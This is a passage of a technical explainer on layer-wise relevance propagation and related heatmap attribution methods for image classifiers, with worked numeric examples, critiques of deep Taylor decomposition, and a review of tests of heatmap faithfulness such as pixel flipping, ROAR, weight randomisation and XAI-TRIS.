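Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ and zᵢⱼ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their sums. In the original paper, the rule has a plus sign before β, the condition is α + β = 1, and one example sets both α and β to ½. With those values, an input that lowers a neuron's sum gets a positive share of that neuron's relevance. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues changed the sign and used settings such as α = 2 and β = 1 for networks, so that such an input gets a negative share.

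### A worked example

Consider a network with two pixels, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and two rectified units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3
h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) = 1
f = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

The first unit contributes 3 to the score and the second contributes 2, so these are their relevances. The basic rule then divides each relevance among the pixels. The pixels contribute 1 and 2 to the first unit's sum of 3, so they get 1 and 2 of its relevance. They contribute 3 and −2 to the second unit's sum of 1. The second unit's relevance is 2, so the first pixel gets 3 · 2 = 6 and the second gets −2 · 2 = −4. In total, the first pixel has a relevance of 7 and the second has −2.

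The table compares this with other rules for the lower layer:

| Rule in the lower layer | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.75 | −0.5 | 3.25 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1 and β = 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input. Around this image, the network is the linear model f = 7x₁ − x₂, and multiplying its weights by the pixel values gives 7 and −2. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) credits Shrikumar and colleagues with first noticing in 2016 that the two methods agree for networks of rectified units in general. So in these networks, the simplest form of LRP is no more stable than the gradient, which can differ greatly between images that look alike.

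With ε = 1, the denominators 3 and 1 become 4 and 2. The pixels get 0.75 and 1.5 from the first unit and 3 and −2 from the second, so 1.75 of the original 5 is lost.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the program propagates relevance only through positive contributions. The second unit's only positive contribution comes from the first pixel, so that pixel gets all of the unit's relevance. The attributions still add up to 5, but the second pixel now has a relevance of 2 instead of −2. Brightening this pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, and blacking it out raises the score from 5 to 7. Both rules conserve relevance, but they give the pixel opposite signs, and the positive sign misrepresents its effect on the score.

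The last row shows that the alpha-beta rule does not always conserve relevance. The first unit has no negative contributions, so the β term is zero and α = 2 doubles the unit's relevance from 3 to 6.

The range of numbers used for brightness also affects the relevance scores. A pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing to any sum, so the basic rule always gives it zero relevance, which makes zero a hidden baseline. In one of their digit experiments, Bach and colleagues coded white as −1 and black as 1, so that blank areas could count as evidence too. A handwritten "4" then had strong positive relevance in the blank area at the top, because a stroke there would close the loop and make the digit look like a "9". When they traced the network's score for "9", the same area counted as evidence against a "9".

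### Extending the method to Fisher vectors

For a Fisher vector classifier, the program works backwards in three steps. It first divides the score among the D entries of the vector. The final classifier is linear, so each normalised entry φ_d gets its own term in the weighted sum and an equal part of the constant:

R_d = c_dφ_d + b/D

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues treat the square root and the length normalisation as part of the classifier, so they assign all the relevance of a normalised entry to the corresponding raw entry. Length normalisation makes each normalised entry depend on all the raw entries, but the method does not divide the relevance among them.

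The second step divides the relevance of each entry among the local descriptors. If Ψ_d(l) is what descriptor l adds to entry d, the basic rule gives

R_l = Σ_d R_d · Ψ_d(l) / Σ_l′ Ψ_d(l′)

If an entry is zero for every descriptor, the program shares its relevance equally among them.

In the third step, the program spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels in its patch. A pixel's relevance is the sum of its shares from all the patches that contain it. With patches of 24 by 24 pixels, a descriptor with relevance 5.76 gives 0.01 to each of its 576 pixels. This step ignores how the descriptor was computed, so the heatmaps are much coarser than those for neural networks.

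The original paper shows how coarse these heatmaps are with a different bag-of-words classifier, trained to tell images with polygons from images without them. The training labels didn't include the polygons' positions, but the heatmap showed positive relevance around polygons and weakly negative relevance around circles. The coloured areas extended beyond the edges of the shapes because the larger descriptors covered 36 by 36 pixels.

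### Cancellation between descriptors

The original paper stated that its formula for bag-of-words models also covered Fisher vectors, since the shares still add up correctly when some are negative. *Analyzing Classifiers* acknowledges that this formula tacitly assumed mostly non-negative entries. Unlike the counts or soft assignments in ordinary bag-of-words models, the deviations in a Fisher vector can cancel, which can bring the denominator close to zero.

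The signed square root makes this worse. In a network of rectified units, a neuron with a tiny sum also has tiny relevance under the basic rule, so dividing the relevance by the sum roughly cancels the effect. But if the sum for a Fisher vector entry falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its square root only falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The ratio of the square root to the sum rises from 10 to 100, and the descriptors' shares grow with it.

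For example, two of the one-number descriptors from the earlier example, at −1 and 1, have first-order entries of about −1.414 and 1.389, which add up to −0.025. If the Fisher vector entry has a relevance of 1, the available rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Descriptor at −1 | Descriptor at 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 56 | −55 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.379 | −1.354 | 0.025 |
| Epsilon, ε = 100 | 0.0141 | −0.0139 | almost 0 |
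| Absolute values | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The basic rule turns a relevance of 1 into two huge numbers of opposite sign. The absolute-value rule splits relevance according to size and ignores sign. It conserves relevance and needs no extra setting, but it can't show that one descriptor raised the entry while the other lowered it. The epsilon rule keeps the signs but doesn't conserve relevance.

Bach and colleagues compared these remedies by replacing the most relevant descriptors first and measuring how quickly the score fell. They report that the epsilon rule gave the best heatmaps even though it violates conservation, and they used ε = 100 for the rest of their evaluation of Fisher vectors.

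This is less extreme than it looks in the table, because an image has thousands of descriptors. If the contributions to an entry add up to 400, the entry still passes on 80% of its relevance. A large ε therefore mainly suppresses the entries in which descriptors cancel, which is probably why it helps. But the heatmap values no longer add up to the score, which violates conservation, the main constraint that defined the method.

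Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, made the heatmaps finer by extending the backward pass into the descriptor. Each first-order or second-order entry contains the deviation of one number in the descriptor, so they assigned the entry's relevance to that number. They then traced the relevance back through the principal component analysis to the 128 numbers of the original SIFT descriptor. SIFT divides its patch into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and records 8 edge directions in each, so the program can spread relevance over one cell at a time instead of the whole patch, which makes the resolution 16 times higher.

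They describe this division as exact, but it leaves out the soft assignment, which multiplies the deviation and depends on all the numbers in the descriptor. They needed the epsilon rule again for the step through the principal component analysis, and chose ε = 100 by looking at the heatmaps, which is a weak basis because a heatmap can look convincing without matching what the model computes.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

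Montavon and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of LRP rules had been mainly heuristic, and proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a theoretical justification. It builds on a standard way to approximate a function near a chosen point. For an image x, the user picks a similar image x̃ for which the score is zero, called a root point. The relevance of pixel p is then the slope of the score at the root point, multiplied by the difference between the two images:

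Rₚ = ∂f/∂xₚ(x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

If the score measures the presence of a building, an ideal root point is the same photograph with only the building blurred. The difference between the two images is then zero outside the building, so only the building's pixels get relevance.

Searching for such images is slow and can fail, and the nearest root point may look identical to the original, as Bach and colleagues noted. The formula also omits higher-order terms, so the attributions may not add up to the score.

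Deep Taylor decomposition avoids a search for one root of the whole network by finding a separate root for each neuron. The second unit in the worked example computes 3x₁ − x₂ = 1 and has a relevance of 2. Its sum is zero at every point on the line 3x₁ = x₂, and different choices on that line divide the relevance differently:

| Root point | How it is chosen | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
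| (0.7, 2.1) | nearest point on the line | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| (0.67, 2) | reduce only inputs with positive weights | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | black image | 6 | −4 |

The second row is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which Montavon and colleagues call the z⁺-rule, and the third row is the basic rule. Each rule corresponds to a different comparison point.

Montavon and colleagues recommend the z⁺-rule for layers whose inputs can't be negative, such as the outputs of rectified units. For the first layer, they derive another rule that keeps the root within the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Both rules conserve relevance and never make it negative if the network has a single layer of rectified units, followed by a sum, and no positive biases. Montavon and colleagues require non-negative relevance because they assume that the image contains no evidence against the class. The worked example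 doesn't meet this assumption, since the second pixel lowers the score.

"Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition" tested deep Taylor decomposition on a network with 400 hidden units that looked for a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. All the methods compared put most of the relevance on the target digit. With deep Taylor decomposition, the pixels' relevance also added up to the network's output score, while a Taylor decomposition with one root point for the whole network lost a large part of that total.

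For deeper networks, the derivation also assumes that each neuron's relevance equals its output multiplied by a positive constant. This lets the program apply the one-layer rules repeatedly without searching for root points.

### Objections to the theory

Sixt and Landgraf argue that this derivation is invalid. For a network of rectified units, the first-order formula is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input image. Otherwise the slope at the root may have little to do with the network's behaviour at that image. Dividing the problem layer by layer doesn't help, because they prove that the permitted region for the roots can't become larger than the network's own linear region. The rules used in practice don't keep the roots inside that region.

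To check, they calculated the root points for a three-layer network with random weights, using 1,000 random inputs. A root in the same region as the input must have the same gradient. None of the rules they tested achieved this for every input, and one did so for only 38.7% of them. Some root points produced exactly the same output as the original input, so the difference between the two points can't explain the output. A small untrained network is enough to disprove a general claim, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained classifiers.

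Their other main result concerns how the root points are chosen. If the root stays the same for all inputs near the image, the whole procedure reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) · (x − x̃)

where the program multiplies each slope by its own difference. This is gradient times input with a different baseline, although the purpose of the theory was to find something more stable than the gradient. If the root is allowed to move with the input, the formula gains a term that depends on how the root moves. The theory hardly restricts this term, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any heatmap at all.

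Another option is to replace the rectified unit with a smooth function, which has no separate linear regions. But each layer would then add another derivative, so a network with n layers would require derivatives of order n, and nobody knows how these would behave.

In practice, the user chooses the propagation rules. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 paper by Montavon and colleagues that advises inspecting the network's layers and asking the person what kind of explanation is easiest to understand. Kindermans and colleagues have proposed learning the root points from data instead.

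This critique removes the theoretical guarantee, but it doesn't prove that every LRP heatmap is wrong. A rule without a valid derivation may still rank regions usefully, and only experiments can show whether it does. A derivation that allows so many outcomes lends little support to any one of them.

### Rules that ignore later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (2019), an earlier paper by Sixt and co-authors, found that heatmaps produced with the z⁺-rule depend very little on the network's later layers, which are most directly involved in distinguishing the classes.

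The reason is that the rule multiplies relevance by non-negative shares at every layer. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and the program passes 60% of a neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. The table shows how much reaches the first neuron from two different starting points:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts at first neuron | All relevance starts at second neuron |
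|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 49.6% |

After three layers, it makes almost no difference where the relevance started. The product of the matrices that pass relevance from layer to layer quickly approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column has the same pattern. Only the overall amount of relevance can still vary, and programs usually remove that difference by rescaling the heatmap for display. The heatmap therefore looks nearly the same for "dog" and "cat", or if someone randomises the last layer. The gradient doesn't have this problem, because negative weights keep the patterns different.

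Kohlbrenner and colleagues partly solved the problem by using the z⁺-rule only in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers at the end, which makes the heatmap change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the heatmap still ignores the later convolutional layers. If the last convolutional layer has an output of 8 by 8 positions, the basic rule can only brighten or darken a fixed pattern within an 8 by 8 grid.

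In 2022, Arras and colleagues claimed that explanations from deep Taylor decomposition did not have these problems, based on an experiment in which a network answered questions about pictures of simple objects. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment and found that the heatmaps from the z⁺-rule looked the same when they traced the score for an incorrect answer or asked the network a different question. This is strong evidence against treating such a heatmap as the reason for one particular answer.

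*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts the observation but interprets the heatmaps as representing the input information that the network uses, not a score for each input. It also notes that such methods have found misleading cues in training data. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed for. If the heatmap shows only what information is available to the later layers, it could be nearly the same for every class and still be correct. But it would not divide the score of one class among the pixels, which is what LRP was introduced to do.

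### Transformers

The original LRP rules assume that each output is a function of a sum with one term per input. Attention and layer normalisation don't have this form. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) cites 2022 work by Ali and colleagues showing that both steps break conservation.

Layer normalisation gives the same result for the list (0, 3, 6) as for (0, 6, 12). If the score depends on the list only through this step, multiplying every number in it by the same positive factor leaves the score unchanged. The relevance assigned by gradient times input therefore always sums to zero over the list, however high the score is.

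Ali and colleagues avoid this by treating some results of the forward calculation as constants. For example, the standard deviation of (0, 3, 6) is 2.45, and dividing by a fixed 2.45 is a linear step. They also hold the attention shares fixed, so the output for a patch is a weighted sum of the values from all patches, which can be divided using the ordinary rules. Bach and colleagues had done something similar for Fisher vectors when they ignored the interaction caused by length normalisation.

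However, this approach doesn't explain the attention shares themselves. In the earlier example with three patches, a change in the third patch lowered the first patch's share of attention. If the first patch has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, that change lowers the output from 0.79 to 0.47. The third patch still gets no relevance, because its value adds nothing to the sum and it affects the output only through the attention shares.

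AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also passes relevance through the softmax and the query-key product, so it can give relevance to a patch for its effect on attention. DAVE, a 2026 method by Wróbel and colleagues, again holds attention and the normalisation constants fixed. It also averages over transformed copies of the image to remove the grid pattern that the transformer's patches leave in heatmaps.

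### Relevance as a random walk

*Playing the Network Backward* offers a common framework for gradients and the alpha-beta rules. For the z⁺-rule, the framework is equivalent to a random walk from the score to the pixels. In the worked example, the walk goes to the first unit with probability 3/5 and to the second with probability 2/5. From the first unit, it goes to the first pixel with probability 1/3 and otherwise to the second pixel. From the second unit, it always goes to the first pixel. The walk therefore ends at the first pixel with probability 3/5 · 1/3 + 2/5 = 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.4. Multiplying these probabilities by the score of 5 gives 3 and 2, the same relevances as before.

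To include negative weights, the paper turns the walk into a game between two players. The turn passes to the other player whenever the walk crosses a negative weight, and a pixel's relevance is the difference between the two players' visits to it. The paper proves that one version of the game reproduces the gradient of a network of rectified units and another reproduces the whole family of alpha-beta rules. Deep Taylor decomposition had covered only the case α = 1 and β = 0.

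The game also has settings that lead to new rules. The temperature setting controls how evenly the walk spreads over the possible routes. A temperature of 1 gives the alpha-beta rules, and a lower one concentrates relevance on the strongest route. Two networks can have similar heatmaps but different walks, so comparing the walks can show that their calculations differ. This may help when randomising the later layers hardly changes the heatmap, because the comparison covers the routes as well as where they end.

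In a case study on a vision transformer, one of the new rules placed relevance on the object better than every method it was compared with, including those designed for transformers. Holding the attention shares fixed gave a localisation score of 0.711, compared with 0.624 with the full gradient through the attention block. The configuration was selected for its localisation, so these figures somewhat favour the new rule. Localisation also differs from faithfulness. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water and would get a poor localisation score.

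## How to test whether a heatmap is right

A heatmap can be faithful, meaning that it matches what the classifier computes, it can mark the parts of an image that carry information about the label, and it can help the person looking at it. A heatmap that does one of these may not do the others. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water and uses a patch of harbour wall to correct for the lighting. A faithful heatmap highlights both the water and the wall, but only the water predicts the label. The wall is a suppressor variable, which improves the prediction without carrying information about the label itself. Neither region shows someone where the boat is.

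Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a deep network and a real photograph, so researchers have to test heatmaps indirectly.

### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Pixel flipping is the most common test of faithfulness. A program ranks the pixels, or small square regions, by the relevance the heatmap gives them. It replaces the top region with something else, such as random colours, and runs the classifier again. It then repeats this with each region in turn, leaving the earlier replacements in place. If the heatmap is faithful, the classifier's score should fall quickly.

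Samek and colleagues (2017) condensed the resulting curve into one number. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the total number of replacements, the number is the average fall in the score:

A = [1/(L + 1)] · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

They then average A over many images. Suppose an image scores 10 for "boat", and replacing three regions in the heatmap's order lowers the score to 6, 4 and then 3. The falls from the original score are 0 (before any replacement), 4, 6 and 7, so A, their average, is 4.25. If a random order gives scores of 9, 8 and 6, A is 1.75. Because A depends on the classifier and the size of the regions, a single value means little, so researchers compare heatmaps with one another and with a random ranking.

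Pixel flipping keeps earlier regions hidden as it hides new ones, so it can detect effects that occluding one input at a time misses. In the earlier bicycle example, either wheel was enough for the full score, so hiding one wheel had no effect. Pixel flipping hides the second wheel while the first is still hidden, and the score drops to 0. But the test uses only the order of the regions. Doubling every value in a heatmap would not change the result, so pixel flipping cannot show whether the values themselves are correct.

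A more serious objection is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with forty squares of random colour may score low because the network was not trained on images with such squares, even if they cover nothing it relied on. The choice of replacement also matters, as the choice of baseline does.

Hooker and colleagues (2019) responded with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed heatmaps for all the training and test images, replaced the highest-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with a uniform colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. Because this network has seen such images before, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information. On ImageNet, a new network still classified more than 60% of photographs correctly when 90% of the pixels in each image were removed at random. Plain gradients, integrated gradients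 and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network) did no better than this random choice. Some methods that average squared gradients over noisy copies of the image did better.

But ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps. If the original network used only the water and the heatmap correctly marked it, a new network trained without the water could learn to recognise the boat instead. Its accuracy would stay high, so the correct heatmap would fail the test. ROAR therefore comes closer to measuring how much information was available only in the removed pixels. Rong and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since cutting out exactly the pixels of a boat leaves a boat-shaped hole. They proposed filling the gaps with noisy estimates from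 the surrounding pixels and skipping the retraining.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that removal-based tests give better scores to heatmaps that highlight suppressors. In the earlier example, the model f = x₁ − x₂ used the second input to cancel noise in the first. For an image with the label −1 and inputs of 0.5 and 1.5, the score is −1. Setting the second input to 0 changes the score to 0.5, which gives the wrong class. Pixel flipping therefore correctly counts the suppressor as important to the model, but this doesn't show that the input predicts the label.

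Haufe and colleagues also note that different measures of faithfulness rank the same explanation methods differently. A developer can therefore make a new method look good by choosing the measure that favours it.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that keeps the image the same and randomises the network's weights. They replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then randomised the layer below as well, and continued down to the first layer, recomputing the heatmap at each step. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so if the heatmap still looks the same, it can't be showing what the network learned.

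Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the outputs of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network. The z⁺-rule of LRP has a similar weakness, since its heatmaps depend little on the later layers. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so that there was nothing to learn about the classes, and compared the heatmaps with those of properly trained networks.

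Binder and colleagues (2023), some of whom had developed LRP, disputed the use of this test to rank methods. They had noticed that its ranking differed from pixel flipping's, and gave two reasons for distrusting it.

A useless heatmap can easily pass a test that randomises the network's weights and checks whether the heatmap changes. A program that ignores the network and fills each heatmap with fresh random noise gets the best possible score, because its picture changes completely after every randomisation. The test can expose a heatmap that doesn't depend on the weights, but a good score does not show that a heatmap is correct.

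Their other reason is that heatmaps from before and after randomisation can legitimately share some similarity. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and a neuron with a large output below the random layers usually still has a large influence on the score. Suppose two neurons have outputs of 10 and 1, and random weights of 1 or −1 replace the learned ones. The first neuron then contributes 10 or −10 and the second contributes 1 or −1, so the first dominates whatever the random weights are. A faithful heatmap of the randomised network would still highlight the region that activates the first neuron. The test therefore shouldn't require a heatmap to change completely, but a heatmap that doesn't change at all should still fail.

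Hedström and colleagues (2024) revised the test in two ways. One version averages each heatmap over noisy copies of the image before comparing it with others, which reduces the effect of random fluctuations. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes. A heatmap of pure noise is already as disordered as it can be, so it no longer gets a good score. But a heatmap that becomes more disordered may have been wrong before the randomisation, so this version also tests only whether the heatmap depends on the weights.

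### Changing what the network learned

A random network is an extreme comparison. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, instead compared networks that were all well trained but had learned different things about a watermark. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the collection:

- confounded: a translucent watermark covers part of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helps to predict the label
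- balanced: the watermark is on half of the photographs of each animal, so it does not predict the label
- no watermark.

Performance here is the probability that a network scores a random dog photograph higher for "dog" than a random cat photograph. Networks trained on the confounded photographs reached 0.92 on new photographs of the same kind, but only 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced photographs scored about 0.89 on all three versions. The first group had clearly come to rely on the watermark, and a useful heatmap should show the difference.

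Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test photographs, with and without the watermark, and computed the average importance of a pixel in the marked area relative to the average over the whole image. Without the watermark, this ratio was usually close to 1. With it, the ratio was around 2, whether or not the watermark had been informative in training. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains for the confounded and balanced networks:

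| Method | Watermark is in the test photograph | Watermark was informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 67% | 3% |

Deconvolution is an early relative of guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP is a version of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance if it had been informative during training, so training does affect the heatmaps. But they gave it the most importance in networks trained on images without watermarks. A person could not have told from a single heatmap whether the network relied on the watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously used the same LRP settings to trace a network's decisions to a watermark.

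An edge detector marked the watermark too, which suggests that the methods respond to whatever stands out in a picture. Clark and colleagues tested this by retraining the networks with the brightness code reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed equally well. Yet with the epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the marked area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks. This is probably because these methods multiply by a pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline. The watermark brightens the pixels, which moves them towards 1 under the usual code and towards 0 under the reversed one. The alpha-beta rule and deconvolution still gave the marked area more importance, as the edge detector did.

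A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on photographs in which lightness helped predict the class scored 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 on balanced ones. But four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter photographs than in darker ones, regardless of how the networks were trained.

These results don't prove that the heatmaps were unfaithful. A watermark can change a network's score even if it was uninformative in training, for instance because the network subtracts it from the fur underneath. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test photographs had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the mark affected them too. Clark and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the watermark's role in training, not with its effect on each score. They also took absolute values, which hides whether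 the mark counted for or against a class, and they used one type of convolutional network with the default settings of each method. But the experiment does show that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence, on its own, that the network learned to use it as a shortcut, although heatmaps are commonly read that way.

### Images with known answers

Researchers can test whether a heatmap marks what is informative by building images in which they choose where the information is. Wilming and colleagues did this for linear problems and found that most methods could not tell important inputs from suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the approach to non-linear problems.

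Each XAI-TRIS image contains noise and one or two tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris. In the version with 64 by 64 pixels, the main tasks are:

- linear: a T near the top left means one class, and an L near the bottom right means the other
- exclusive-or: both shapes are always present, and each is either brighter or darker than the background. If both are bright or both are dark, the image belongs to one class, and if they differ, it belongs to the other
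- rotated: each image contains a T or an L, which can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.

The benchmark uses two kinds of noise. In one, every pixel varies independently. In the other, a filter smooths the noise so that neighbouring pixels are bright or dark together. With smoothed noise, the background next to a shape reveals part of the noise on the shape, and a network can use it to cancel that noise. These background pixels are suppressors, so the benchmark counts any importance a heatmap gives them as an error.

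The original benchmark compared 16 explanation methods on three kinds of network. For the exclusive-or and rotated tasks with smoothed noise, an edge detector came closer to the known answer than nearly all of them. This counts against the methods, because an edge detector uses no information about the network. But the result is partly due to the benchmark's design, since the shapes have sharp outlines and smoothed noise does not.

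### PatternLocal

The pattern method described earlier removes suppressors from the explanation of a linear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted it to non-linear models under the name PatternLocal. It explains one image in two steps:

1. A method such as LIME fits a linear model g to the classifier's behaviour around the image.
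2. The program goes through the training images and gives more weight to those that resemble the image. For each input j it computes

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, g(x)) / [Var(g(x)) + λ]

where λ is a small number that keeps the result stable. On photographs, an input is usually a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels.

An exclusive-or problem illustrates the method. The class depends on whether two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The classifier receives only x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The third input is a suppressor, which the best classifier uses to cancel the noise by taking the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂.

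Suppose that s₁ = 1, s₂ = 3 and d = 0.5, so the inputs are 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5. The slopes of the product at this point are 3, 1 and −2, so gradient-based methods give the suppressor, x₃, a larger weight in absolute value than x₂. The linear model with these weights is g = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃. If we substitute the hidden signals, the noise cancels and leaves g = 3s₁ + s₂. If the signals have a variance of 1, the covariances of the three inputs with g are 3, 1 and 0, so weighting the inputs by covariance gives the suppressor no weight.

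Gjølbye and colleagues present this zero as exact for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a small neighbourhood the inputs vary together much less. If the noise also has a variance of 1 and the program weights the examples with a bell curve one unit wide, the covariances are 1.33, 0.67 and −0.33. The suppressor's value is no longer zero, although the suppressor matters less than in the gradient. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the result returns to the proportions 3, 1 and −2. The user therefore needs a wide neighbourhood to remove suppressors and a narrow one for the linear model to fit the classifier.

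On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal did better than all ten alternatives on the exclusive-or task and on the rotated task with independent noise. On the rotated task with smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods but was no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in the exclusive-or task, every method except PatternLocal got worse, which is good evidence that PatternLocal reduces the effect of suppressors.

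Results on more realistic images were mixed. The researchers used brain scans into which a program had inserted artificial lesions, and trained a network to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. They compared each heatmap with the true lesions in two ways. The earth mover's distance is the amount of work needed to move the heatmap's importance onto the lesions, as if it were a pile of sand. The importance mass error is the share of the importance that lies outside the lesions:

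error = 1 − (importance inside the lesions) / (total importance)

It doesn't penalise a heatmap for leaving out part of a lesion, since the network may not need all of it. For both measures, lower is better:

| Method | Distance | Error | Distance, top values only | Error, top values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
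| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

On complete heatmaps, PatternLocal did better than only LIME. Even the best method, integrated gradients, put 89% of its importance outside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that many moderately important superpixels inflate PatternLocal's errors, and they consider it more realistic to look only at areas with an importance above 0.9. With that threshold, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose error varied widely between scans. Their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks does not fit these figures.

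Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned PatternLocal's settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, on images whose correct answers they knew. Someone explaining a real classifier has no such answers. The method also compares the same location across many training images, which makes sense for brain scans but not for ordinary photographs, where a wheel can be anywhere. They acknowledge this limitation.

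### Explaining the model or the data

According to Haufe and colleagues, the tests disagree because nobody has defined what the methods are supposed to find. Developers usually start with an algorithm and then show that it gives plausible results on a few datasets. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, did not define which inputs would be the correct ones to highlight, so importance in effect means whatever the algorithm computes. Rules such as completeness do not solve this problem because they exclude some bad explanations without specifying a correct one.

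Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, turn that into a formal problem, design a method to solve it, and then check the method both mathematically and on data with known answers. They point out that users have different needs: a regulator may ask whether sex unduly affects a hiring model's decisions, a doctor may ask whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer may only want to know which inputs the model can do without. A list of the inputs the model uses would be enough for the developer but not for the regulator, because a model can use sex either to discriminate or to remove the influence of sex from other inputs.

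One proposed formal requirement is the statistical association property, which a method has if every input it marks as important is statistically related to the label. LRP, LIME, integrated gradients, plain gradients and the usual forms of Shapley values lack this property because they give importance to suppressors, which are inputs that improve a model's predictions but are not themselves statistically related to the label.

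As with the pattern method, explaining a model and explaining its data are different aims, so a method that highlights a suppressor has not necessarily failed to explain the model. Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods try to identify the inputs a model uses, but they object that people then use the results for other purposes, such as finding shortcuts in the training data, identifying causes of a disease, or deciding which treatment to change. They are right that the model alone does not contain enough information for those purposes.

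Their requirement is also too strict for interactions. It applies to each input separately, and in an exclusive-or problem no single input is related to the label. In the XAI-TRIS version, if all four combinations are equally common, the T is bright in half the images of each class and dark in the other half. None of its pixels predicts the class alone, so a method that met the requirement could not mark any of them, although the whole T is part of the benchmark's correct answer. A definition suitable for image classifiers would have to cover sets of pixels, which brings back the problem of having far too many sets to examine.

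Sarpong and Commey more modestly propose that studies report choices such as the baseline along with the heatmap. That would make disagreements easier to understand, but it wouldn't show which choices suit a particular purpose, which is what Haufe and colleagues are asking for.

### Whether heatmaps help people

A heatmap could be faithful and still be of no use to anyone, so some researchers have tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's decisions. Colin and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,150 participants, who first studied images together with the classifier's decisions. Most groups also saw heatmaps from one of several attribution methods. The participants then predicted the classifier's decisions for new images. If the heatmaps had taught people how the classifier worked, those who saw them should have done better than a group that had seen none.

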